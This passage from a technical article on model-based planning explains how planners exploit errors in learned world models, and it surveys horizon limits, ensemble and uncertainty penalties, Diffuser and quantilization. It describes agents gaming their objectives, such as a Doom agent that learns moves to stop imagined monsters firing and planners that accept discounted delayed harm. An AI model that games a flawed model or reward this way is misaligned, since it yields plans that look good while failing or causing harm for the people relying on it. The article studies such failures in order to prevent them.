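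The same pattern can appear with an accurate simulator if the search samples too few futures. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a tree search that samples possible futures from the current state, on the RockSample benchmark problem. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. An engineer who changes the number of samples may therefore have to change the depth too.

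### Other ways to restrict the planner

Arumugam and colleagues showed that a shorter horizon is one case of a general trade-off. For any restricted set of policies, the planner's loss is at most the sum of two amounts:

- what the designer gives up because the best policy may lie outside the set;
- twice the largest error the model makes in valuing any policy inside it.

A larger set reduces the first amount and increases the second. Besides a lower discount, the experiments tested two other restrictions, or regularisers. One was to plan as if the agent will act at random a fixed share of the time. Plans that exploit a model error often need a precise sequence of actions, which random actions disrupt. An intermediate amount of randomness did best, and less was needed as the data grew. The results were almost the same as those for the discount, perhaps because random actions make distant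 states harder to predict and so reduce their influence.

The other restriction was a smaller policy network. Arumugam and colleagues learned a model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, from 40,000 episodes and then trained policies inside it. As the policy network grew from 1 to 2,000 hidden units, its reward in the model kept rising, but its reward in the actual environment fell once the network had more than about 250 units.

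A CEM planner has no policy network, but an engineer could similarly restrict it by making it hold each action for several steps. Any such restriction can exclude useful unexpected plans as easily as plans that depend on false predictions.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether restricting the set of policies can rule out reversed pairs, in which the policy that is better in reality is worse according to the model. It proves that a reversed pair exists in any set that contains some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities (an open subset). The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies in the set exactly as reality does, or when all of them are equally good in reality or according to the model.

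In a made-up example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for each of two doors it opens. It pushes the left door with probability x and the right door with probability y. A push always opens the door, but the model predicts that the right door sticks one time in ten. So the true average reward is x + y, while the model predicts x + 0.9y.

| Policy | Pushes left door | Pushes right door | True reward | Predicted reward |
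|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| B | 59.5% | 40% | 0.995 | 0.955 |

Policy A is better in reality, but the model ranks policy B higher, so the two form a reversed pair. The gradient of each reward is the direction in which a small policy change raises it fastest. Here the gradient of the true reward is (1, 1) and that of the predicted reward is (1, 0.9). Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. If the gradients point the same way everywhere, no such step exists and the model ranks every policy correctly.

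The example also shows that the theorem may matter little in practice. Choosing B over A lowers the reward by 0.005. Pushing both doors every time is the best policy both in reality and under the model, so a planner that searched all the policies would choose it. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a given margin of the best, but if that margin is measured in true reward, picking the wrong policy from the set loses no more reward than the margin.

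The theorem does not cover a planner that compares a fixed, finite list of policies, because such a list contains no open subset. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any finite list has a faulty reward function that turns some preferences into ties but reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same is not true of transition models. Its counterexample has three policies. The first collects the available reward in both of two states, the second in only one of them, and the third in neither. They rank in that order under every possible transition model, so no model can turn a preference between them into a tie.

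That counterexample is harmless because every model ranks the policies correctly. On other lists, a model can easily rank two policies in the wrong order, for example by predicting that a bad grasp will succeed. A short list may therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on the model. It is not known whether some general condition separates the two cases, partly because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

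Every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of reward functions. The proof constructs a faulty reward that assigns each state and action a value proportional to how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better policy does. No designer would write such a reward, so the result does not show that choosing rewards well would prevent exploitation.

### A safe horizon for a given error

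To set aside trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two models T and T′ are ε-exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J(π, T) − J(π′, T) > ε and J(π′, T′) − J(π, T′) > ε.

In the door example, no two policies disagree by more than 0.05 in both directions, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.05.

The longest effective horizon that guarantees this kind of safety is

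H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Here δ is the model's worst-case error. For each state and action, take the event to which the model and reality assign the most different probabilities. The largest such difference over all states and actions is δ.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so a horizon about ten times as long requires an error a hundred times smaller.

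No better formula is possible without further assumptions, as a small example shows. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. One action keeps the agent there, and another has a 1% chance of moving it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the actual expected return is 11 for always staying and 10 for always taking the risk, but the model predicts the reverse.

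Most errors are less damaging. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective horizon of 10 and a worst-case error of 0.14, the model ranked all the policies correctly, even though the formula guaranteed only that no reversal would exceed 5.58.

The tolerance alone does not guarantee that the planner's top choice is good, because the definition does not count a pair in which one policy is far worse than the best one in reality but only slightly better according to the model. However, the proof establishes the stronger result that, within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most ε. The estimate can therefore be at most ε too low for the best policy and at most ε too high for the planner's choice, so the true value of the planner's choice is at most 2ε below that of the best policy.

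Measuring δ for a neural network is another matter:

- A test on recordings gives an average, but δ is a maximum. If the model wrongly predicts with certainty that a ball will pass through a cup in one untested situation, δ is 1, however accurate its other predictions are.
- Even for a single state and action, an engineer would need about 300 trials without a wrong prediction to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice.
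- DINO-WM and LeWM predict one exact latent state instead of a range of possibilities. If that state differs at all from the real one, the two distributions do not overlap and δ is 1, which allows an effective horizon of only 2 at a tolerance of 1.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not strictly apply to these models. It is more useful as a warning about how quickly the tolerable error shrinks than as a way to calculate how far ahead to plan.

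Basing the horizon on a single worst case also makes it the same everywhere, although a model may predict an empty corridor well and a collision badly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead describes a method that learns how much error accumulates from each state and shortens the horizon where that error is large. Policy learning was markedly more efficient with this method than with those it was compared against.

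### What a short horizon leaves out

Discounting can make serious delayed harms count for almost nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a harm worth 100 that occurs after 50 steps reduces the score by only about 0.5, so the planner will accept it for an immediate gain of 1. If γ is 0.99, the same harm reduces the score by about 61. Discounting reduces delayed benefits in the same way. A reward of 10 after 20 steps is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 if γ is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8.

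Under the definitions used so far, accepting a delayed harm of this kind is specification gaming. The model may have predicted the harm correctly, but the objective gives it little weight, so the plan scores well on both the predicted and the actual outcome. A shorter horizon can therefore reduce model exploitation while increasing specification gaming. How much performance is lost by shortening the horizon depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of the rewards and the dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

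A learned value function can restore some of the missing foresight. It estimates the reward still to come from a given state, and the planner adds this estimate to the rewards it predicts itself:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(ẑ_H).

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an objective of this type to keep short plans from being short-sighted. In one test, planners with horizons of 5 and 9 steps eventually performed equally well, though the 9-step planner reached that level sooner. The step-counting networks that Singh and Li and colleagues trained do a similar job for goal images by estimating how many steps remain.

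The value function also has errors, which the search can exploit by choosing a plan that ends in a state whose value the function overestimates. A longer horizon makes a plan's score depend more on the world model and less on the value function, so the better setting depends on which of the two is more reliable.

The same choice arises when a policy is trained inside a model. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a policy on short simulated runs, or rollouts, that start from states the agent has visited in the real environment. Because these states come from all stages of real episodes, the rollouts can cover the end of a long task without going far from a real observation. A value function accounts for what happens after each rollout.

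In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) put the longest reasonable planning horizon at around 15 to 20 steps because prediction errors compound, though the limit varies with the environment. They tried to plan further ahead by adding a second world model with coarser time steps, so that fewer predictions covered the same period. Their agents did not earn more reward than standard methods, and exploitation of the coarser model was a central obstacle.

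### Goals beyond the horizon

Recent measurements with goal images suggest using longer horizons. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested predictors built on five existing image and video encoders. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects. An expert program needed 16 to 53 control steps to finish them, but the planner normally looked only five steps ahead.

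The first test was whether the model scored good actions above random ones. Starting from a point in an expert demonstration, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. It scored each sequence by how close the predicted result was to a later frame of the demonstration. The expert's actions reliably ranked in the top tenth only if that frame was at most five to ten steps away, depending on the encoder. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. Training the predictor on rollouts of five steps instead of one extended the range from five to ten steps for one encoder, but even longer training rollouts did not extend it further.

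Extending the rollout at planning time helped. On four tasks with a target 20 steps away, about 33% of the random alternatives outscored the expert when the model predicted five steps, and none did when it predicted 20. The five-step score was actively misleading on one of these tasks, closing a drawer, where about 75% of the random alternatives outscored the expert.

To separate the effect of the horizon from that of prediction errors, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself and kept the planner's horizon at five steps. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, the success rate at the longer distance was 40%. The two planners measured distance differently, so the comparison is not exact, but even perfect predictions clearly do not let a planner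 reliably reach a goal beyond its horizon. For example, good actions may first move the gripper away from the target, and a short rollout ends before they bring it closer.

Singh points to a similar result with LeWM. Among three versions of the model, those with more accurate one-step predictions succeeded more often on near goals, but the least accurate version did best on distant goals.

A learned score does not always help. Alrasheed and colleagues also trained networks on demonstrations to score progress towards the goal, but these did no better than plain latent distance when the planner controlled the robot. By contrast, learned scores brought large gains in TwoRoom, where the task is only to find a way round a wall.

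Long horizons do not help on every task. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the CEM horizon, without retraining the models. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, rewards on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the original setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The objective probably explains much of the difference from Alrasheed and colleagues' results. If rewards arrive throughout a task, even a short plan collects some of them, and further steps mostly add error. If only the distance to a goal counts, short plans that end far from the goal are hard to rank.

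Intermediate goals are an alternative to long rollouts. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave the five-step planner targets five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. These targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have. A system that generated its own subgoals could generate bad ones, and each subgoal would be a new objective for the search.

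### What replanning can correct

Replanning removes the prediction errors that have built up since the last observation, but it does not extend the planner's view. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with a final goal image, observing and replanning after every control step gave these success rates, compared with observing only once at the start:

| Planning horizon | One observation at the start | Observation at every step |
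|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The gain was larger when the plan could reach the goal. The 30-step planners used six times as much computation as the five-step planner, but a version with a search small enough to use the same amount still reached 47% with replanning.

Observations also made long rollouts safer. Without them, extending the horizon to 30 steps cut success at closing a door from 85% to 35%, but the longer horizon didn't reduce success on any task when observations were used.

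The planner does not have to replan after every action. With nearby targets from an expert, it kept its success rate above 90% on four variants of familiar tasks when it received a new observation only every ten control steps, but it failed when observations came every 25 steps. Less frequent observation saves camera processing and computing time, but the robot acts longer on the model's errors.

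Some mistakes recur each time the planner searches. If a gripper closes beside a cup, the next image will show the cup still on the table. Unless the planner has a record of the failure or someone updates the model, the planner may predict that the same grasp will work and try it again. A new observation also doesn't help if the objective scores the mistake as a success, as with the cups on the floor.

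A new search can also come too late. If a cart needs eight steps to stop and its planner looks only five steps ahead, every available plan ends in a collision by the time the planner first predicts one. The planner needs a horizon of at least eight steps, or a value function that gives a low score to approaching a wall fast.

Frequent replanning also creates more occasions for a harmful first action. If each search had an independent 1% chance of choosing an action that breaks something, 100 searches would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because searches from similar states tend to make the same choices. But if the damage cannot be undone, replanning comes too late, because the agent observes that its prediction was false only after acting on it.

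## Penalising plans for which the model has little evidence

A planner could avoid some harmful first actions by giving a lower score to plans with poorly supported predictions. This requires a measure of how well the data support a prediction. An early experiment had no such measure and instead made the whole model more random.

### Noise in an imagined game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom entirely inside a world model. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from recordings of random play. At each step it outputs a mixture of five Gaussian distributions over the next latent state and predicts whether the agent dies. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a simple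 policy to make the agent survive longer in the imagined game.

In early runs, the agent found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, sometimes for a whole episode. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. The policy received the model's internal memory as an input, which helped the agent find such tricks. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

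As a remedy, they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model samples the next state. The table gives the average score and its spread for agents trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
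| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model sampled so narrowly that it never switched to the part of the mixture in which a monster fires. Almost any policy could survive without a trick, so training did not select for good ones, and the resulting agent did slightly worse than random play in the actual game.

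At higher temperatures the monsters do fire, and tricks for preventing fireballs become unreliable, because they work only if the model responds to the same moves in the same way each time. Dodging works more consistently, so training favours it. The model's noisy version of the game was also harder than the real one, which is probably why the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the model.

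Too much noise makes the score depend more on luck. Fireballs move erratically, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so scores provide less information during training about which policy is better. The agent trained at 1.30 scored lower on average, though its results varied much less.

The score in the model fell with every increase in temperature, so finding the best setting, 1.15, required runs in the actual game. The temperature also adds noise to every prediction, including those that the recordings support well.

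### Several models instead of one

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task, can show where there is little evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner called PETS that uses five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recordings. The networks' predictions tend to agree for situations that occur often in the data, because all five were trained to fit those situations, and to differ more where there is little data to constrain them.

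This disagreement indicates missing data and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike randomness in the environment. If a coin is fair, five well-trained networks will all predict a 50% chance of heads, and more data will not change that prediction. PETS captures both kinds of uncertainty by training several networks that each predict a range of next states instead of a single one.

To score a plan, PETS starts many imagined copies of the current state and advances each with one of the networks. In one version PETS keeps the same network for a copy throughout, and in another it draws a new network at every step. The score is the average reward over all copies. PETS searches with CEM, executes the first action and replans. On half cheetah it matched a leading method that uses no world model, with an eighth as much data.

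PETS does not penalise disagreement between its networks. Averaging lowers the score of a plan that exploits an error in one network, but a plan can still score highest if most of the networks overestimate its reward. Suppose a robot can carry the cups to the crate one by one or slide the whole tray. All five networks predict a reward of 6 for carrying the cups. For the tray, four predict 10, and the fifth predicts that the tray tips over, for a reward of 0. The tray's average is 8, the standard deviation is 4, and the largest gap between two networks is 10.

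| Scoring rule | Cups one by one | Tray | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network only | 6 | 10 | Tray |
| Average of five | 6 | 8 | Tray |
| Average minus 0.3 × standard deviation | 6 | 6.8 | Tray |
| Average minus 1 × standard deviation | 6 | 4 | One by one |
| Score of −10 if the gap exceeds 5 | 6 | −10 | One by one |

The cautious rules score 4 points less if the tray works and 6 points more if it tips, so the tray is the better choice if its chance of working is above 60%. Four of the five networks predict that it will work, which suggests a chance of 80%, but that figure is probably too high for a plan selected by a large search.

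### Subtracting a penalty or ending the episode

The last two rules in the table are simplified versions of two 2020 methods designed for offline learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test anything until training ends.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Write J(π) for what policy π earns in reality, J̃(π) for its penalised score in the model, and U(π) for the discounted sum of u along its imagined path. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the model's unpenalised estimate is off by at most λU(π). For the policy π̂ with the best penalised score, it follows that

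J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The first step holds because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, and the second because π̂ has the best penalised score. The third holds because the model's score for π may be too low by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). If π is the policy that produced the recordings, the error estimates along its path should be small, so the learned policy should do about as well as π or better.

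The guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99. A 1% chance of predicting the wrong next state then carries a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

Yu and colleagues also had no estimator that is certain to exceed the true error. They trained an ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state. As u, they used the largest predicted spread rather than the disagreement between networks, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the typical choice for methods of this kind. The difference matters because, as Chua and colleagues point out, a network's predicted spread can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, where the penalty is most needed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge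 that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee but found it accurate enough to work well.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead. They train four networks f₁ to f₄ and measure the largest gap between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

The imagined episode continues as usual while the gap is below a threshold. Once the gap exceeds it, the episode moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ at 1 and a discount of 0.9, entering HALT immediately brings a total penalty of 9 points, though discounting makes the penalty for a late entry very small.

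A cut-off treats every unsupported action alike. Yu and colleagues argue for a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Kidambi and colleagues collected benchmark results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOReL, which uses a cut-off, averaged 64.4 over twelve datasets, and MOPO, which uses a gradual penalty, averaged 36.6. MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets and MOReL on the other eight. The two methods also train their policies differently, so these scores do not isolate the effect of choosing a cut-off or a penalty.

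Comparisons with unguarded versions of the methods are more informative. MOPO is built on MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, and it beat MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets. On the twelfth, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, the penalty apparently hurt performance, since MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. Kidambi and colleagues ran their method without HALT and found that, on three of four simulated robots, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the policy's score in the model never substantially exceeded its real score.

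### Caution in recent work

Penalties of this kind remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a robotic world model so that policies trained offline can run on physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined episodes much as MOReL does, but with a reward of 0 from then on instead of a large negative one. This discourages a policy from entering uncertain states only if continuing the episode would earn more than 0. If rewards were mostly negative, for example because the robot is penalised for using energy at each step, training could favour policies that seek out uncertain states.

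In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each network in the ensemble as one possible version of reality. It trains an agent with a memory to do well on average across these versions, so the agent can learn to identify which one it is in.

The paper illustrates this with a choice between two levers. The recordings cover only the first, which gives 1 point half the time. The networks make similar predictions for that lever, but the uncertainty is about ten times larger for the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, an agent pulls the first lever forever. NEUBAY's agent tries the second lever briefly and then settles on the better one.

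In 100 pulls, the cautious agent earns 50 points on average. Suppose the other agent needs ten pulls to judge the second lever. It earns 90 points on average if that lever pays 90% of the time, and 46 if it pays 10% of the time. Trying the second lever therefore risks 4 points for a chance to gain 40, but it is much less attractive if the lever can break something.

NEUBAY still uses the ensemble's disagreement, but only to decide where an imagined episode should stop. A value function then estimates the remaining reward, so stopping carries no penalty. The episodes typically run for 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short episodes failed because the value function greatly overestimated this reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds about 95 to the episode's estimated return if it stops after 5 steps, but only about 8 if it stops after 250.

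This complicates the case for short horizons. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best on recordings of poor behaviour, where a better policy has to do something the recordings rarely show. So the evidence doesn't show that caution is always best, even for offline learning. However, NEUBAY's advantage depends on letting the agent experiment once it is deployed.

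### A penalty for unfamiliar plans

A planner can also penalise unfamiliarity directly, without estimating the model's error. Boney and colleagues, whose gradient planner broke the pressure limit of a simulated chemical reactor, did this with a denoising autoencoder. This is a network that learns to remove noise from data. They took short windows of recorded states and actions, added random noise, and trained the network to restore the originals. A familiar window should pass through the network almost unchanged, while an unfamiliar one should come out looking more like the recordings. The planner maximises

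G − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where G is the predicted reward, x is a window of the plan, g(x) is the network's output and α is the weight of the penalty.

For an ideal network, g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x), where σ is the size of the added noise and p is the density of the noisy data. Suppose x is a single number, the recorded values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. Then g(x) = 0.8x, so the penalty is 0.04x². The penalty is 0.04 when x = 1 and 1 when x = 5.

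The reactor task was to raise production quickly by setting three valves over 30 hours. The pressure limit was presumably 3,000 kilopascals, as the paper's appendix states, because the appendix also sets a target of 2,850, although the main text gives the limit as 300. Without the penalty, 10,000 gradient steps produced the plan that exceeded the limit. With the penalty, the same number of steps produced a plan that reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers, and the reactor's behaviour stayed close to the prediction.

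The same penalty also brought both CEM and gradient search to scores of nearly 13,000 on half cheetah. The model was a PETS ensemble in every case, yet gradient search failed without the penalty, so averaging over networks was not enough to prevent the failure.

In a separate test, an agent that planned with the penalty from the start of training learned to run within a couple of episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten and never reached the level PETS reaches after long training. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration, because the penalty discourages the unfamiliar actions from which the agent could learn more.

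### Can a planner exploit the penalty?

The network that computes the penalty also has errors, which a planner could exploit. Boney and colleagues raise this problem but argue that it will not arise with a denoising network, because the network learns the gradient of the log density directly. Their reactor result partly supports this argument, since 10,000 gradient steps gave the search many chances to find an error.

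The argument doesn't hold in general, even for an ideal network. The penalty is proportional to the squared slope of the log density, and that slope can be zero in places where there are almost no data. Suppose half of the recordings pass an obstacle 5 units to the left and half pass it 5 units to the right. Exactly in the middle, the pulls towards the two sides cancel, so the network returns x unchanged and the penalty is zero, although the plan goes straight into the obstacle. The region of low penalty around the middle is narrow in this example, but a gradient planner that starts close to it will move towards it. A real network also gives unpredictable outputs far from its training data, and some of these may resemble the input, which makes the penalty small.

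Ensembles have a similar weakness because their networks can share an error. Suppose each of five networks wrongly predicts success for 1% of bad plans. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about only one bad plan in ten billion. But if all five are wrong about one in a thousand, a search through 9,000 bad plans will find about nine that all five wrongly predict will succeed. Because the networks agree, these plans receive no penalty. A low penalty is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is good when the plan was selected by a large search.

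### Generating plans that resemble past behaviour

A planner can draw its plans from a model of past behaviour instead of searching freely and then penalising strange plans. Janner, Du and colleagues introduced Diffuser, the best-known planner of this type, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise of many strengths and can therefore turn pure noise into a realistic sample.

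1. The network trains on recorded trajectories, each containing the states and the actions together.
2. To plan, Diffuser starts with a trajectory of pure noise and fixes its first state to the robot's current state. If there is a goal state, it fixes the last state too.
3. It removes a little of the noise from the whole trajectory at once.
4. A second network estimates the trajectory's reward, and Diffuser shifts the trajectory slightly in the direction that raises this estimate.
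5. After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the robot executes the first action and plans again.

Diffuser generates trajectories that already contain the predicted states, so it doesn't use a separate world model to predict them one step at a time. In an idealised form, it draws a trajectory τ with probability proportional to p(τ)·exp(w·R(τ)), where p is the density of past behaviour, R is the estimated reward and w is the strength of the guidance in step 4.

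Drawing plans from past behaviour protects against errors in the reward network only while the guidance is weak. Suppose the network estimates a reward of 5 for 99.9% of past behaviour and wrongly estimates a reward of 10 for the other 0.1%. Diffuser produces the overrated behaviour 0.1% of the time with no guidance, 13% with a guidance weight w of 1, and 96% with w at 2.

Later systems changed the guidance and the data. Decision Diffuser (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) generates only states and uses another network to infer the actions that connect them. It takes the desired reward as an input instead of following the gradient of a reward network. This leaves no reward network whose errors a plan could exploit, but the model must still extrapolate when the requested reward is higher than any in the recordings. AdaptDiffuser (Liang and colleagues, 2023) generates new trajectories, filters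 them for quality and trains on those that pass. This widens the range of plans it can produce, but training on any false trajectory that passes the filter makes similar plans more probable under the model.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Quantilization limits how much selection can increase the frequency of bad plans. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer picks a fraction q and a base distribution of plans that are acceptable on the whole, such as plans people have used before. The planner then does the following.

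1. Draw N plans from the base distribution.
2. Rank them by predicted score.
3. Choose one at random from the best qN.

With N at 1,000 and q at 0.1, the planner picks at random among the best 100 plans.

Suppose each plan also has a hidden cost that is never negative and that the score may ignore, such as damage outside the camera's view. Let C be the average hidden cost of a plan from the base distribution. The hidden costs of the best qN plans cannot add up to more than the hidden costs of all N plans, which are N·C on average. A random choice among the best qN therefore has an expected hidden cost of at most

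N·C / (qN) = C/q.

At q = 0.1, this limit is 10 times the base average. If 1% of the base plans break a cup, the quantilizer breaks one at most 10% of the time. It reaches 10% only if all the cup-breaking plans rank in the top tenth. In that case, a planner that always takes the highest-scoring of the 1,000 plans might break a cup nearly every time.

Taylor also showed that no other rule achieves a higher expected score while keeping the same limit for every possible hidden cost. Because the hidden cost could fall entirely on any one plan, the limit requires that no plan become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that restriction by making the best plans 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest.

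If the planner takes the best plan from N draws, qN is 1 and the limit is N·C. Executing the top-ranked of eight proposals from a network, as CriticJEPA can do, therefore raises the expected hidden cost at most eightfold compared with executing a random proposal. If the planner then improves the proposals by gradient descent, the limit does not apply, because the improved plans are not draws from the base distribution.

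Replanning weakens the limit too. If a robot chooses a new action from the top tenth five times in a row, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the total factor at 10, the robot would have to choose each action from the top 63%, which leaves little room for improvement. It could instead choose a whole plan once, but it would then lose most of the benefit of new observations.

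The risk under the base distribution also has to be low enough, because multiplying it by ten may be acceptable if it is negligible but may not be if it is moderate. If a network learns the base distribution from recordings, the limit is relative to what the network generates, including its mistakes, and not to what the people in the recordings did.

### Predictable harm and useful surprises

MOPO and MOReL address model exploitation. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods assume the reward function is known. If the model is perfect and the error estimate is zero, the penalised reward equals the stated reward, so a planner can game it without penalty.

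Methods that penalise unfamiliar plans or draw plans from past behaviour can also limit specification gaming. Suppose a robot has often pushed objects across a table but never over the edge. The networks in an ensemble may all correctly predict that a long push removes the cups from the image, so the ensemble would not penalise the plan. A denoising penalty might still lower the plan's score, because no recorded trajectory looks like it.

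| Method | Plan with an uncertain prediction | Harmful new plan that the model predicts well | Good new plan that the model predicts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | Lower score if networks disagree | No restraint | No restraint |
| MOPO and MOReL | Penalty or HALT if the estimator detects it | No restraint | No restraint |
| Denoising penalty | Penalty if unfamiliar | Penalty | Penalty |
| Diffuser | Rare if guidance is weak | Rare if guidance is weak | Rare if guidance is weak |
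| Quantilization | At most 1/q times as likely as in the base | At most 1/q times as likely as in the base | At most 1/q times as likely as in the base |

Quantilization is the only one of these methods with a guarantee against specification gaming. It can help even if the world model doesn't represent vases and no penalty in the objective could protect them. If people in the recordings walk around vases, plans that break vases are rare in the base distribution and stay fairly rare after selection. But if the people often break vases, none of these methods would treat the breakage as unusual.

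The last two columns of the table are identical because none of the methods distinguishes harmful unfamiliar plans from useful ones. If one base plan in 10,000 slides the tray into the crate, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that plan, even if the model correctly ranks it first. Lowering q can raise that chance, but it also loosens the limit on hidden harm.

Penalising estimated error allows more new plans than penalising unfamiliarity does. Yu and colleagues tested this using recordings of half cheetah running, with a new reward for jumping as well as running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO scored 4,017 and MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 2,971. In a second test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run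 at 2,312, while MBPO scored only 14. In these cases the penalty helped the agent find better behaviour than any in the recordings, presumably because the model's predictions were still accurate for movements somewhat different from the recorded ones.

Better scoring cannot make up for missing data if the model has no basis for predicting the outcome of the best plan. Kidambi and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from recordings will, in some environments, fall short of the best policy by a definite amount because the recordings lack some of the actions that policy needs. They also tested MOReL on two equally large sets of recordings, one from a partly trained policy and one from random actions. With the random recordings, the return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on the hopping robot and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the four-legged one.

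## Testing a planner by executing its plans

Collecting better data, shortening horizons and adding penalties all have drawbacks, so it helps to know whether a particular planner needs them. With a simulator, an engineer can find out by executing plans and counting how many work. Evaluations usually execute only the plan that the search returns. If that plan fails, the engineer can't tell whether the search never found a working plan or found one and then dropped it. In a November 2026 preprint, Tian and colleagues propose a test that distinguishes these cases and apply it to publicly released models.

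### Problems solved and then lost

The test works as follows.

1. Choose a set of problems, each with a start state and a goal image.
2. Run the search on each problem and save the plan it would return after every iteration. In CEM, an iteration is one round of sampling and refitting.
3. Reset the simulator to the start state and execute each saved plan from beginning to end, without replanning.
4. Record which plans solve the problem by the task's own success criterion, such as the dot ending within a set distance of the goal.
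5. Count the problems that the plan of at least one iteration solved. The adversarial rate is the share of these problems that the final plan fails.

The search never receives the results, so it runs exactly as it would without the test.

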